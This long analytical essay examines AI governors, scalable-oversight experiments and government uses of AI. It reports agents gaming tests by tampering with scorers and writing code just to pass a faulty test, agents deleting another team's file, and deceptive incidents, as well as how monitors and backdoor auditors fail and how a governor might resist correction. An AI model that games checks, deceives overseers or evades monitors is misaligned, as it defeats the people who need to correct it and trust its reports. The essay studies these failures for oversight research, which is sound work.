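Governments already delegate power to experts whose reasoning most citizens can't follow. Central banks are Rost's main example of how this can work. Elected politicians let them set interest rates independently, because politicians are tempted to stimulate the economy before an election. In return, central banks have to be transparent, for instance by publishing minutes. Their leaders have to answer questions from the legislature, and politicians can replace them when their terms end.

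Legislators have several checks on a central bank, and a weakness in one doesn't disable the others. If the bank's minutes are vague, legislators can still question its governor, with help from economists on their staff. If the governor's answers are evasive, they can see for themselves whether inflation is near its target, and they can object to a reappointment.

All of these checks rely on legislators and their advisers being able to judge the bank's performance for themselves. They might be unable to judge a superintelligent governor's. Its published reasoning and testimony wouldn't help if nobody understood them. People might see that a crisis had ended but be unable to tell whether the governor had ended it or caused it. Dismissal has no clear equivalent for an AI, which might also be able to avoid any sanction people tried to impose.

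Checks are much less effective when they are not independent. Suppose there are three checks and each misses a serious abuse 20% of the time. If they fail independently, all three miss it 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time. If they all depend on the same ability and fail together (a correlated failure), all three miss it 20% of the time, or 25 times as often. Adding a fourth check of the same kind would not reduce that rate. Rost finds the same pattern across his six tests, because legitimacy, accountability and non-domination all depend on people being able to evaluate the governor.

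Limiting the governor's job may keep some checks independent. Rost suggests restricting it to areas where people can assess outcomes. If a treaty AI reported a secret data centre, for example, inspectors could go to the address and look without needing to understand how the AI had found the site. But they would have no comparable way to find data centres that the AI had missed or decided not to report.

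### What Rost assumes

Rost assumes that the AI is at least trying to fulfil its mandate, and says that his whole question is moot if alignment is unsolved. This assumption strengthens his conclusion, because it means that even a well-intentioned governor would fail. He also assumes a single AI, which limits how widely his conclusion applies, and he accepts that several AIs with different objectives might do better on resilience and non-domination.

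Rost also considers whether his tests made this result inevitable. They come from democratic theory, which requires that citizens understand and contest what their rulers do, so a ruler whose reasoning exceeds human understanding seems certain to fail. He replies that the tests give varied results for human institutions. Central banks, for example, mostly pass on accountability, while algorithmic sentencing partly fails on legitimacy.

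This reply doesn't fully answer the objection. It shows that some human institutions can do fairly well on the tests, but all of those institutions consist of people or work under people's supervision. It doesn't show that a superintelligence could pass the legitimacy test, and Rost's definitions come close to ruling that out. His requirement that a proposal pass all six tests is also stricter than what people accept from existing institutions, none of which passes perfectly. His sorting of failures is more useful, because designers can use it to see which ones they could work on now.

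### A benevolent ruler that nobody can remove

The strongest argument for an AI governor, according to Rost, is that it might govern well. If a system prevented wars and stopped reckless companies from building dangerous AI, many people would care more about that than about whether they could follow its reasoning. He replies that somebody still has to decide what counts as a good result and notice when the governor stops producing it. A sufficiently capable governor could influence the statistics people use to judge it, and it might be the only one able to tell whether those statistics still measure what people care about.

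Rivals who would never accept each other's inspectors might also accept a neutral AI, but its neutrality would depend on the people who built it. Critics asked Goertzel how anyone could trust the Nanny's developers not to include a secret override. He answered that an open, international project would make this less likely, and that developers suspected of hiding a password might expect others to torture them for it. In the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, a small American committee controls the aligned superintelligence. An appendix leaves open whether the committee's members eventually give up that power or use it to end democracy. So even an AI governor that obeyed its instructions perfectly could leave whoever instructed it in permanent control of the world.

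Speed is an advantage when a dangerous system is already running and no simple threshold would catch it, but acting quickly doesn't require general authority. A government could let an AI regulator pause a suspicious training run immediately and leave every further decision to officials. A mistaken pause would delay the developer, but a human could reverse it the next day. Goertzel's Nanny could take irreversible actions as quickly as this regulator could pause a run.

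A bad singleton would be much harder to recover from than a bad government. Bostrom points out that when one country adopts a ruinous economic system, others may overtake it or intervene, some of its people may emigrate, and those who stay can see that life is better elsewhere. None of this is possible if a single agency rules everyone. With good surveillance, a singleton might also suppress every internal challenge and last indefinitely.

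A small annual risk adds up over a long rule. If a governor had a 0.1% chance each year of going irreversibly wrong, the chance over the Nanny's 200 years would be 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%. At 1% a year it would be about 87%. Nobody knows the real figure, and a world without a governor has its own annual risk of catastrophe, perhaps a higher one. But people could respond to what they learned about that risk, whereas they could do little about a flaw in a governor that resisted correction. Goertzel answered only "Oops" to one of the objections he listed, that somebody might notice a fatal flaw soon after the Nanny took over, when it was too late to undo the mistake.

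Even if nothing ever went wrong, people would be safe only because the governing AI wished them well. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human power to override AI, quotes Pettit's contrast between being protected from arbitrary interference and merely avoiding it "because the powers that be quite like you". On this view, a master who treats people kindly still dominates them. The paper also notes that if domination could wrong an AI, a human right to override it at any time, for any reason, would wrong it in the same way.

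Someone who thought humanity would otherwise go extinct might reasonably accept such a ruler, and Pettit's argument doesn't show that they would be mistaken. But it does give them a reason to want the ruler's term to be short. Roman dictators served for at most six months, and Cincinnatus, the most famous of them, resigned after sixteen days in 458 BC. The people around him expected him to leave and could have punished him if he had stayed.

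Rost's authority would likewise need periodic renewal. But if, after twenty years, it were the only thing preventing dozens of companies and governments from running dangerous systems, a legislature that ended its mandate would leave all of them free to do so. The legislature would have a real choice only if people had kept some other way to restrain those systems, including inspectors who still knew how to do the job.

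## Experiments in which weaker AI systems oversee stronger ones

An AI overseer only watches and reports, which is a much smaller job than governing. If an overseer could do this well while being less capable than the system it watches, step 3 of the case for a machine regulator would be wrong, and officials could rely on a weaker AI that they understood fairly well. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods that let weaker judges, human or AI, supervise more capable systems. They have no superintelligence to test these methods on, so they have weaker models supervise stronger ones and measure how much the capability gap matters.

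An early result, from 2023, was weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels is sometimes more accurate than those labels. More recent experiments mostly test whether a weak model can catch a strong one that is making mistakes or trying to deceive it.

### Oversight as a game

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game between a "Guard", which is the overseer, and a "Houdini", a usually stronger model that tries to get past it. They rate both with the Elo system, which chess players use. If the Guard's rating is *G* and the Houdini's is *H*, the Guard's expected chance of winning is

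1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*) ÷ 400)).

Equally rated players each win half the time. A Guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9% of games (1 ÷ (1 + 10)), and one rated 800 points below wins about 1%.

These ratings measure skill at one game. To measure general ability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. They expected that a model below some minimum general ability can't really play a game, and that above this minimum, skill rises steadily with general ability until the model plays as well as the game allows.

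They tested this on a simple game in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by saying 1 and then bringing the total to 6, 11, 16 and 21. As expected, models stopped improving once they had found the best strategy. Even a superintelligence would lose if it went second against a child who knew this strategy, so an overseer doesn't always need to be as capable as the system it oversees, although few forms of real oversight have a winning strategy.

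### Mafia, debates, backdoors and wargames

Engels and colleagues then had up to 14 models play four games that resemble oversight more closely. The last column of the table gives their estimate of how often oversight succeeds against an opponent 400 points ahead in general ability.

| Game | The overseer's task | Who gained from more general ability | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
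| Mafia | Five villagers talk and vote to find the one player who is secretly killing them | Both sides, but the villagers more | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the right answer after two debaters argue opposite sides | The judge, but not the debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor decides whether a program contains hidden malicious behaviour | Both sides, but the attacker more | 10.0% |
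| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | The monitor, but hardly the AI | 9.4% |

The result for Debate looks much better than the others, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time.

The last column assumes a gap of 400 points, but the models' ratings ran only from 1103 to 1377, a range of 274 points, so every figure in it extrapolates beyond the data. This matters most for Backdoor Code, where even the strongest attackers tested succeeded only about half the time against the weakest auditors. The 10% estimate depends on attackers continuing to improve faster than auditors. Stronger models did better as attackers because more of their backdoors worked, not because the backdoors were harder to spot. Once all of a model's backdoors work, it cannot improve any further in this way, so auditors might do better than the estimate.

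Other simplifications make the games too easy for the overseer. The backdoors each sat in one short program and were often obvious to people, whereas real attackers can spread malicious code across several files. The models also deceived only because the researchers told them to, and a model with its own reasons to deceive might try harder.

### Chains of overseers

People could also work up to overseeing a much stronger AI in several small steps. They would use a system they trusted to oversee a slightly stronger one. If that went well, they would trust the stronger system to oversee the next. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. It is a version of the idea that people might govern a modest AI that in turn governs a stronger one.

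Every step has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain works is the product of the chances at each step. Smaller steps are individually safer, but there are more of them. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how the overseer would do against an opponent of equal general ability. Suppose the final system is 800 points above the first overseer, and that each point of general ability adds one point of skill on both sides. The formula that Engels and colleagues derive then gives these chances of success:

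| Number of steps | If the game is even at equal ability | If the overseer has a 400-point advantage at equal ability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 25% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 33% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 23% |

With two steps, for example, each opponent is 400 points more capable than its overseer, which cancels the overseer's 400-point advantage. The overseer then has a 50% chance of succeeding at each step, so both steps succeed 25% of the time. With four steps, the overseer's chance at each step is 76%.

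More steps help only when the game favours the overseer, and only up to a point. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best in an even game. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the best number of steps increased with the capability gap, because added capability helped overseers more than it helped their opponents. In Backdoor Code, two steps were best for mid-sized gaps and one step was best for larger ones.

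Even in this favourable example, the best chain fails two times out of three. Engels and colleagues point out that US safety standards for nuclear reactors require the chance of core damage to stay below 1 in 10,000 a year.

### AI judges of stronger models in 2026

Debate looks more promising in experiments with more recent models. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker models judge stronger models' solutions to programming problems and visual puzzles. The stronger model argued for its solution unopposed in the baseline version, while the debate version added a critic that could agree or disagree with it.

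Debate helped in three of the five pairings. The judge's score, which averages its accuracy on right solutions and its accuracy on wrong ones, rose by 7 to 16 percentage points. In one of these pairings, debate raised the score by 14 points even though Gemini 3.1 Pro could solve 62.5% of the puzzles by itself and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, could solve only 12.5%. Most of the benefit came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions.

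In the other two pairings, debate made no clear difference. The critic there was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges also checked solutions less often once a critic had spoken, and summarised the critic's objections instead of testing them. Further rounds of rebuttal added nothing in any pairing, so a single critique may be enough. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but the result suggests that any agency that wants an AI overseer should test in advance whether its critic is better than its judge and whether the judge checks what the critic says.

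This experiment mostly concerned honest mistakes. The models argued for what they believed, and each critic was one of the stronger models. Engels and colleagues warn that advanced debaters might instead cooperate to deceive the judge, leaving no honest critic.

A weak model may also be useful without grading answers. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) used weak models to write critiques, and the stronger models improved over successive rounds of training on those critiques. Pointing out a possible flaw can be easier than deciding whether a whole answer is right. But the stronger model has to make good use of the criticism, and a system trying to mislead its trainers might not.

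*FormalJudge* (2026) paired a small AI judge with a conventional logic program. The judge extracted individual facts from the record of an agent's actions, and the program checked whether those facts were consistent with the agent's claims. With this help, a judge with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) detected deception by agents with 72 billion far better than ordinary AI judges did. The method's advantage grew as the agents got larger. Asking an ordinary judge to reason for longer did not reliably help, because the agents' false stories were coherent. Like a proof checker, the logic program can test only what someone has expressed as a checkable claim, so it misses any other lie.

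### Overseers with the same blind spots

An agency that did not trust one AI overseer could use several, but they might fail together, as the political checks on an AI governor might. If each of three overseers misses 10% of violations, only 0.1% get past all three when their mistakes are independent, but 10% do when they have exactly the same blind spots.

Real AI judges fall somewhere in between. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For each item, the majority answer from 100 people counted as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would have been expected to agree on a wrong answer less than once.

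Kohli converts the average correlation between the judges' errors, *c*, into a number of independent votes. For *k* judges it is

*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *c*).

The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, on a scale where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that they coincide completely. The nine judges were therefore equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more similar judges could not raise that number above about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge.

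Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since people disagreed about many of them too. But Kohli found that the items' difficulty explained only a small part of the problem. If three overseers' errors had the same correlation, and the overseers failed either identically or independently, all three would miss about 4% of violations, 40 times the rate if their errors were independent.

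A natural remedy is to choose overseers from different developers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested it with 15 models whose weights anyone can download. They show that if two overseers have error rates *p* and *q*, and their errors have correlation *c*, both make the same error with probability

*pq* + *c* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)).

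In one of their tests, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. For two overseers that each miss 10% of violations, this would reduce the share that both miss from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving each overseer's miss rate to 5%, with the correlation still at 0.36, would reduce that share to 2.0%. Gorbett and colleagues found that mixing families had a small and inconsistent effect on how often two models accepted the same false claim. An agency would probably gain more from choosing accurate overseers than from choosing overseers from different families.

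Changing the kind of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built to make decisions, and found that both tended to make the same errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' errors become more alike as they become more capable. If that continues, AI overseers will become less independent as people come to rely on them more.

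Gorbett and colleagues also tested a way to find shared errors without knowing the right answers. They gave models pairs of claims such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and people could see this even if they didn't understand the subject. After a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, the method found between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in their written answers. It misses every case in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent.

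AI judges also favour answers from models in their own family. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from four model families compared answers from those same families, though no judge assessed its own answers. Each family's answers got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from its own judge than from the other three. This bias partly reflects familiarity, since the judges could predict text from their own family more easily. A larger and more basic flaw was that the judges chose a different winner 55.4% of the time when the researchers swapped the order of two answers. These were fairly old models, and newer ones may be more consistent.

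AI judges can also overrate models without favouritism. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrate less accurate models, especially those from their own developer or family, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer. A company that used its own model to oversee its other models would be particularly exposed to this problem.

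### Cheating that spreads

Overseers also face AI systems that fail together. The AI security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant repeated five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

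OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, so a model's developer is a poor guide to how often it cheats. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news article, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1%.

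Rates like these may be misleading for agents that work in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The rules required each agent to report a problem it could not solve and forbade writing code just to satisfy the test.

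Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams with a shared record of everyone's code. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. An inspector who tested agents one at a time would therefore have seriously underestimated the danger of cheating in teams.

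Vaid then added an AI reviewer, which rejected 171 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that saw a cheat after the review, 59 still cheated. The rejected code stayed in the record, where other agents could see how it passed the test. An overseer that only labels bad work may therefore do much less good than one that can remove it, though Vaid did not test removal.

Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early. When the record contained one cheater and no verdict on its work, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. In a similar experiment where the system had already accepted the cheat, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

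In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours, a single planted cheater was enough to make cheating spread. When honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round to 30% three rounds later. Warnings kept it at 12%. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule, so the cheating does not always last.

The behaviour also depends heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. All the tasks were programming problems with the same kind of flaw, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Still, the agents in the July attack on Hugging Face also used a message board to share ways around the rules, and nobody had planted those.

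### The arithmetic of alerts

An overseer can fail by raising too many alarms as well as too few. Suppose agents at a large company take a million harmless actions a day, and an AI overseer wrongly flags 1% of them, producing 10,000 false alerts a day. If each takes a person five minutes to review, the company would need about 104 reviewers working eight-hour days for the false alerts alone, nearly three times the number of people in the EU AI Office's safety team.

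If the agents also took 100 harmful actions a day and the overseer caught 90 of them, only one alert in 112 would be for a real violation. A reviewer who dismissed every alert without reading it would be right more than 99% of the time, and tired reviewers might start to do that.

The company could add a second AI overseer and send people only the actions that both flagged. If the second overseer also had a 1% false alarm rate and the two made mistakes independently, there would be 100 false alerts a day, about one day's work for one person. But if each overseer independently caught 90% of the 100 harmful actions, both would flag only 81 of them, so the company would miss 19.

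Correlated errors reduce the benefit here too. If the overseers' false alarms were as correlated as the errors in Kohli's panel, people would still receive about 4,000 false alerts a day, and reviewing them would take 41 people. If both overseers raised exactly the same false alarms, the second would save no work.

A more capable overseer could help more. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) tested how well monitors could tell deliberate cheating from honest failure, which is far more common. Changing a small monitor's instructions mostly exchanged missed cheats for false alarms. A small monitor with 8 billion parameters flagged honest failures only modestly more often than honest successes, so its alarms were close to indiscriminate. A more capable monitor did better on both kinds of error, but it detected an unfamiliar trick without classifying it as cheating. This is evidence for a weaker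 version of step 3. An overseer may not have to match the system it watches, but a very large gap in capability makes its reports much less useful.

Blocking every flagged action automatically would remove the review work, but the company's agents would then lose 10,000 harmless actions a day.

### Much larger gaps

In the experiments by Engels and colleagues, the widest gap between two models was 274 points. By the Elo formula, people would still prefer the weakest model's answer to the strongest's about 17% of the time. A superintelligence would presumably be much further ahead of us than that, but Chatbot Arena could not measure how far, because its ratings come from human votes. If voters could no longer tell which of two answers was better, they would split their votes evenly, and the ratings would show no gap.

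If the formula held anyway, long chains would be unreliable. In the favourable example above, four steps crossed an 800-point gap with a one-in-three chance of success. Eight steps of the same size would cross 1,600 points with a one-in-nine chance, and twelve would cross 2,400 with a one-in-27 chance. The decline would be slower if general ability helped overseers more than their opponents, as it did in three of the four games.

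Developers would also have to repeat the process for each new generation of AI. Suppose oversight had a 90% chance of succeeding with each generation, a new generation arrived every six months, and one failure meant permanent loss of control. The chance of still being in control would fall below half after about three and a half years. With a 99% success rate, it would take about 35 years.

Current agents are much easier to watch than this suggests. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue that predates the July attack, includes 25 cases in which an agent both exceeded its instructions and deceived someone. No agent in the catalogue effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every catalogued incident. Overseers therefore seem well worth having now, and the monitors OpenAI had left switched off in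 July might have given a day's warning.

That record may not last as models improve. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an AI monitor to count how often models cheated in its tests, and treats the counts as minimums because the monitor may have missed some cases. It also warns that more capable models could cheat in ways that are harder to detect, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

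The results give little reason to trust a chain of AI judges across a very large capability gap when the judges have only their own judgement to rely on. They are more promising for tasks where the overseer has a built-in advantage, such as judging a claim that a logic program can check. An agency could also test its overseers by secretly planting violations among the agents' real work and counting how many the overseers catch. But people can plant only the kinds of violation they have thought of, and a superintelligence might commit others.

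## Governments that already use AI to draft, inspect and decide

In September 2025 Albania became the first country to name an AI system as a minister. Other governments use AI to draft regulations, advise judges and choose which companies to inspect. None of these systems is close to a superintelligence, but unlike experiments with AI judges, they show how real officials treat a machine's advice.

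### Diella, Albania's virtual minister

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped people find services on e-Albania, a government website. Albania's National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built it with Microsoft, using language models from OpenAI. By mid-2025 Diella had helped people obtain more than 36,000 documents, although the website's older software still produced them.

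On 11 September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella as a cabinet member to oversee all public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services. He said it would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism, and promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption", according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025).

The legal documents gave Diella much less. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running a "virtual minister". DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) explains that Diella was not on the list of cabinet members and that the constitution requires every member to be human. A month after the announcement, DW found no evidence that Diella made any decisions. Besmir Semanaj, an IT specialist, told DW that it was "just a chatbot". The government had not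 disclosed Diella's code or training data, or who supervised it.

More than a year later, Diella is not known to have awarded a contract or rejected a bid. In a speech in late 2026, Rama said the government was ready to start building a new electronic procurement system, according to *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, a press release from the government's Media and Information Agency. Diella would compile a file on each business from more than 40 public registers, so companies would no longer have to collect certificates. It would also oversee the drafting of technical specifications, the calculation of budgets and the evaluation of bids, but people would still make the decisions. A second virtual assistant, Gjoni, is to join it, according to 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*.

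Reports of the timetable conflict. Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi”, Ibrahimaj* (2026) reported on 7 October that the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, expected procurement officials to start using AI that autumn. The Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj* puts her target at autumn of the following year, which fits better with Rama's account that nobody had yet built the system.

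In the same speech, Rama said that contracts negotiated directly, without a public notice, had fallen from 31% of all procedures in 2012 to 2.4% the previous year. If these figures are right, Albania's procurement had improved greatly before Diella had any role in it.

### Diella in the Constitutional Court

The video of Diella that Rama played to parliament in September 2025 included the line "I may not be human, but I am constitutional". Thirty-nine opposition members disagreed and asked the Constitutional Court to strike out the parts of the president's decrees that referred to a virtual minister. The court rejected their request on 8 October 2026, almost 13 months after the first decree.

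Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) reproduces the court's statement in full. The judges considered three grounds for reviewing the decrees and found that none applied. The disputed wording did not lay down general rules, the members of parliament were not themselves a party to a conflict between branches of government, and there was no constitutional official whose appointment the court could examine.

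The court published its full reasons in November. It described Diella as a tool for processing procurement data, not a minister in the legal sense, according to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026). A program has no legal capacity, so the rules on who may become a minister do not apply to it. Two judges dissented and would have struck out the wording. The majority left it in force but held that using AI cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026).

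The ruling keeps responsibility with people, but it also means that the rules on eligibility and incompatible jobs do not apply to Diella, however heavily officials come to rely on it. Those rules help to keep unsuitable people away from public money. Other rules would have to provide that protection, and Albania had few of them when two Albanian civil society organisations, KShH and SCiDEV (2025), looked into it. They found that the state's guidance on AI was not binding and contained no mechanism for oversight or liability.

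### The corruption inquiry at AKSHI

Meanwhile, prosecutors were investigating AKSHI, the agency that built Diella. They accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which relays an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project. The authorities have ordered more than €40 million in assets seized. The agency's director and her deputy face charges, and a court placed both under house arrest, Tirana Times reported. In August police also arrested a businessman whom prosecutors consider a central figure, according to Tirana Times' *Was a Key National Security Institution Penetrated by Organized Crime?* (2026). As of mid-August, prosecutors had not indicted any of the accused, and the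 suspect tenders did not include Diella's development.

The inquiry therefore doesn't show that anyone tampered with Diella. But it raises a question from a New York Times story, reposted by Alfapress, about whether someone could program an AI minister to ignore certain evidence of corruption or could give it inaccurate data. Someone could still bribe the people who maintain the program, even though the program itself can't take bribes.

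Corrupt officials might be able to rig a tender without tampering with the program. If they write a specification that only one company can meet, an AI that scores the bids impartially will choose that company. IntelliNews reported that prosecutors also suspect criminals of kidnapping a technology entrepreneur in 2025 and threatening to kill him unless he withdrew his appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. An AI that only compares bids would not detect that a competitor had been frightened away.

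### Drafting and cutting rules

In the United States, AI has no ministerial title but has had more influence on government rules. In July 2025 the Washington Post reported that the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team President Trump had set up, had a tool meant to go through about 200,000 federal regulations and find those that no law required. The team expected to eliminate about half of the 200,000 by January 2026. The housing department had already used the tool to make decisions on 1,083 sections of regulations in under two weeks.

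An employee there told the Post that the tool had made several errors, wrongly concluding that the people who wrote some rules had misunderstood the law. Staff who knew the law could catch such mistakes. A US agency usually must also publish a proposed repeal, invite comments and answer the important ones. A court can overturn the repeal if the agency's reasons are poor. The agency's leaders sign the decision and have to defend it.

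The transportation department also planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini and aimed to have a draft ready for White House review within 30 days, ProPublica reported in January 2026. Its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that they did not need perfect rules, or even very good ones, saying, "We want good enough." In one demonstration, Gemini produced a document that looked like a proposed rule but seemed to lack the legal text itself, according to a staff member who watched. One wrong number in a plausible safety standard would be much harder to spot than missing text.

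The United Arab Emirates went further in April 2025, when its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office. The office's AI system is meant to link federal and local laws with court rulings and public services, track the laws' effects, and suggest amendments. The government expected the system to speed up lawmaking by up to 70%. It also announced that an AI system would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026. People still approve the laws, but the country's parliament, the Federal National Council, has only an advisory role. Vincent Straub, a researcher at Oxford, warned in the Financial Times that such models still produced false information and were too unreliable to trust. These errors are less likely to be found in a country where few people can challenge a draft law.

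### Searching for financial misconduct

Financial supervisors mostly use AI to decide what to examine more closely. In a 2017 speech, Scott Bauguess, then the SEC's acting chief economist, described a program that reads the documents investment advisers must file. In tests on past data, it was five times better than random selection at finding language that might justify referring a firm to the enforcement division.

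Most of the advisers such a program flags can still be false alarms. If 2% of all advisers deserved a referral, about 10% of those it flagged would. Bauguess acknowledged the false alarms and said expert staff examined the results critically. A false alarm takes some of an examiner's time and inconveniences the firm, but it does not punish anyone. The SEC's commissioners vote on a case before the agency brings it.

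Missed cases are harder to count. The program learned partly from the results of past examinations, so it may miss the kinds of misconduct that earlier examiners missed. An agency could check for this by also examining some firms at random.

### State v. Loomis

The best-known American ruling on a machine's advice to an official is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin case about COMPAS, a program that scores offenders' risk of committing more crimes. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a police officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him a high risk, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score because the company that produced it kept the scoring method secret.

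The state's Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It ruled that judges may consider the scores when sentencing, but must not use them to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Judges must give other reasons that would support the sentence on their own. They must also receive written warnings, including that the scores rest on data about groups of offenders and that nobody had yet validated the program on Wisconsin's population.

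It is very hard to tell whether a judge has obeyed this rule. A judge who sees a high score may find the offender's record more alarming, and sincerely cite the record as the reason for a long sentence. Loomis's judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. He may have been right, but nobody could test this, because he had already seen the score.

European data protection law gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. If the exception is based on a contract or consent, they can still contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. This is a better test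 than asking whether a human signed the form, but applying it requires evidence of how often officials depart from the system's advice.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, either by following its bad advice or by missing a problem because it raised no alarm. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for it in two experiments with 605 and 904 members of the public and a third with 1,345 Dutch civil servants. Participants saw a prediction of how well each of three teachers would perform, then decided which one should lose their job. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the three experiments.

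This is mildly reassuring, but the civil servants may have been unusually wary. They took part soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, having used an algorithm to help choose whom to check. The experiments also compared two sources of advice, so they don't show how much damage bad advice does.

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues measured that damage among doctors in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans using suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI, but that the researchers had chosen. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

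| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The experiment had no group without suggestions, so some of the difference may reflect how much the correct suggestions helped. But even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the scans wrong when the supposed AI's suggestion was wrong.

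Officials can also ignore a machine. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found that judges in Kentucky changed their bail decisions after a 2011 law required them to consider a risk score, but gradually returned to their old habits. An agency can find out which problem it has by asking officials, at least in a sample of cases, to record their own decision before they see the machine's. It could then count how often they changed their minds and how often they were right to do so.

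### Signing thousands of decisions

Even officials who want to check an AI's advice need time to do it. If ten officials each work eight hours a day and decide 40 cases a day between them, each case can get two hours of one official's time. If an AI prepares 4,000 cases a day and the same ten people have to sign them all, each case gets 72 seconds. The law may still call them the decision-makers, but they can do little more than look for obvious mistakes.

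Something similar has already happened at Cigna, a private American health insurer. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had signed more than 300,000 refusals of payment in two months, after a computer program picked out the claims. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, or about 100 hours in total, compared with 25,000 hours if they had spent five minutes on each. Cigna disputed the report and said the process helped it pay doctors faster for routine tests.

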